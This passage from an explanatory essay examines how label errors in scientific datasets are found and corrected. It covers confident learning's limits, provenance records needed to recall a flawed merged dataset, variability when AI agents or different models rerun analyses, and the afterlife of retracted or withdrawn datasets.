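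Confident learning relies on Northcutt and colleagues' assumption that the chance of an error depends only on a record's true class. For example, people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. Errors that depend on the source break this assumption. In the earlier Covid-19 example, the healthy volunteers were labeled "COVID-19", like the patients. A model trained on everyone except one volunteer may recognize the laboratory and confidently predict "COVID-19" for that person too. Because the prediction matches the wrong label, confident learning doesn't flag it. Holding back the whole study would be more likely to expose the error, unless other studies contain the same one.

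Real errors can be much harder to find than planted ones. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested how well confident learning finds label errors in 40,000 scanned document pages. A review had already found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the pages. With default settings, confident learning found fewer than a quarter of these labels. It also estimated the error rate at only 2% to 6%, depending on the model, so a laboratory relying on it would have thought its labels more accurate than they were. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found more of the errors (24% to 38%), but about half or more of the flags were false alarms.

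*Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) also reports that the method gains precision but loses much recall, especially when wrong labels have already weakened the model. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) found that a rival method, which needs only the finished model, did better in every run when errors were unevenly spread between classes. For data in tables, *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (2026) cites benchmarks in which how well such detectors worked depended heavily on the dataset and the type of error.

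Using evidence from outside the suspect labels avoids much of this problem. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small, carefully curated set of records to correct a much larger one. A biological fact can also serve as the reference. *CanID*, a paper on classifying childhood cancers, cites two studies that compared the recorded sex of samples with the activity of sex-specific genes. They found mismatches in 40% to 46% of gene-activity datasets, although these affected few samples overall. The paper also cautions against relabelling suspect tumour samples without thorough review by pathologists.

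### What a recall needs

Suppose a chemist discovers lab B's unit error two years after the merged dataset came out. To repair the damage, the laboratory has to find every value the error affected and every model trained on those values. Each part of the provenance record provides different information for this search.

| What to record | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Source file, its version and the original row | Every value that came from lab B's table |
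| Code version for each step | Every value that went through the faulty conversion |
| Model name, exact version and date | Every value that depends on a model with a known fault |
| Prompt and settings | Every decision made under a misleading instruction |
| Reviewer's decision and what the reviewer saw | Other records approved on the same mistaken grounds |
| Dataset release and list of record identifiers | Every model trained on the affected rows |

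Searching a source column for "lab B" could miss some of the affected values. The pipeline averaged the two laboratories' results to get a pIC50 of 8.8, so that value's record must link to both. The error can also reach rows with no data from lab B. If the pipeline scaled all potencies by the dataset's average, lab B's inflated values changed every row, and the laboratory has to rerun that step for the whole dataset.

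The last row of the table is the hardest to keep complete, because the people who run a repository don't know who has trained a model on its data. Developers have to note which release they used and which records they kept. The accession numbers that revealed the benchmark overlap in scBaseCount would also work for a recall.

### Rerunning the code or the agent

If the laboratory saved the code, it can correct the conversion and run the pipeline again. With the same source files and software versions, ordinary code should change only the values that the correction affects, so comparing the old and new tables is a useful test. If values unrelated to lab B change, something else is wrong.

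Having an agent redo the whole job is riskier, because it may make different choices about columns, duplicates or missing values. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 reanalyse published studies. The models reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases, but often with a different effect size. More detailed instructions made no meaningful difference. Some of this variation is legitimate, since a short hypothesis rarely determines every step of an analysis. But in a recall, the variation would make it hard to separate the effect of the correction from the effects of unrelated choices.

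Changing the model can also change the result, even when the code stays the same. Yang and Wang had eight models score children's essays from a trial of a reading programme. The programme's effect was 0.44 with human scores but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models' scores. In a second study, on Russian state television, results from some models supported the original finding, while results from others suggested the opposite.

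A company may also withdraw a model, so recording its name doesn't guarantee that anyone can run it again. A laboratory should save the model's outputs as well, including rejected ones. Baumann and colleagues recommend reporting every model, version, prompt and setting tried, and releasing the model's labels with the human ones.

Agents that reproduce published results might eventually help with recalls, but they still need a way to handle merged data. *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026) describes a system that works on a single large survey and doesn't yet handle matching and provenance across several datasets.

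### What happened after datasets were corrected or withdrawn

A 2020 study used traces of microbial DNA to tell cancers apart, and its machine-learning models were almost perfectly accurate. In 2023, Abraham Gihawi and colleagues showed that most of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human. They also found that a step in transforming the data had given each type of cancer an artificial signal, which the models had learned. This second mistake was a silent error in a transformation pipeline, though no AI agent was involved. *Nature* retracted the study in 2024, but more than a dozen other papers had already used the same data, and the retraction did not correct them.

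Taking a dataset offline doesn't end its use either. In 2019, Duke University and Microsoft withdrew two large image collections, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, after criticism over privacy and surveillance. Kenneth Peng and colleagues found in 2021 that researchers were still using copies and derived datasets. These collections were withdrawn for ethical reasons, but a dataset withdrawn for errors could remain in use in the same way.

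Researchers often correct test data first, because test sets are small enough to check by hand. After Brunello and colleagues corrected parts of the logic datasets FOLIO and MALLS, the measured performance of the same models shifted by up to 23 points. They left the much larger training sets for future work, so any model trained on those sets has still learned from the uncorrected formulas.

Some teams retrain models to measure the effect of a correction, as Graber's team did with PDBbind. There seems to be no count of how often developers retrain models already in use after someone corrects the data. Retraining a small model of compound potency may take an afternoon. Retraining a large model of gene activity is expensive, so its developers have a reason to publish a warning instead, which only helps users who read it.
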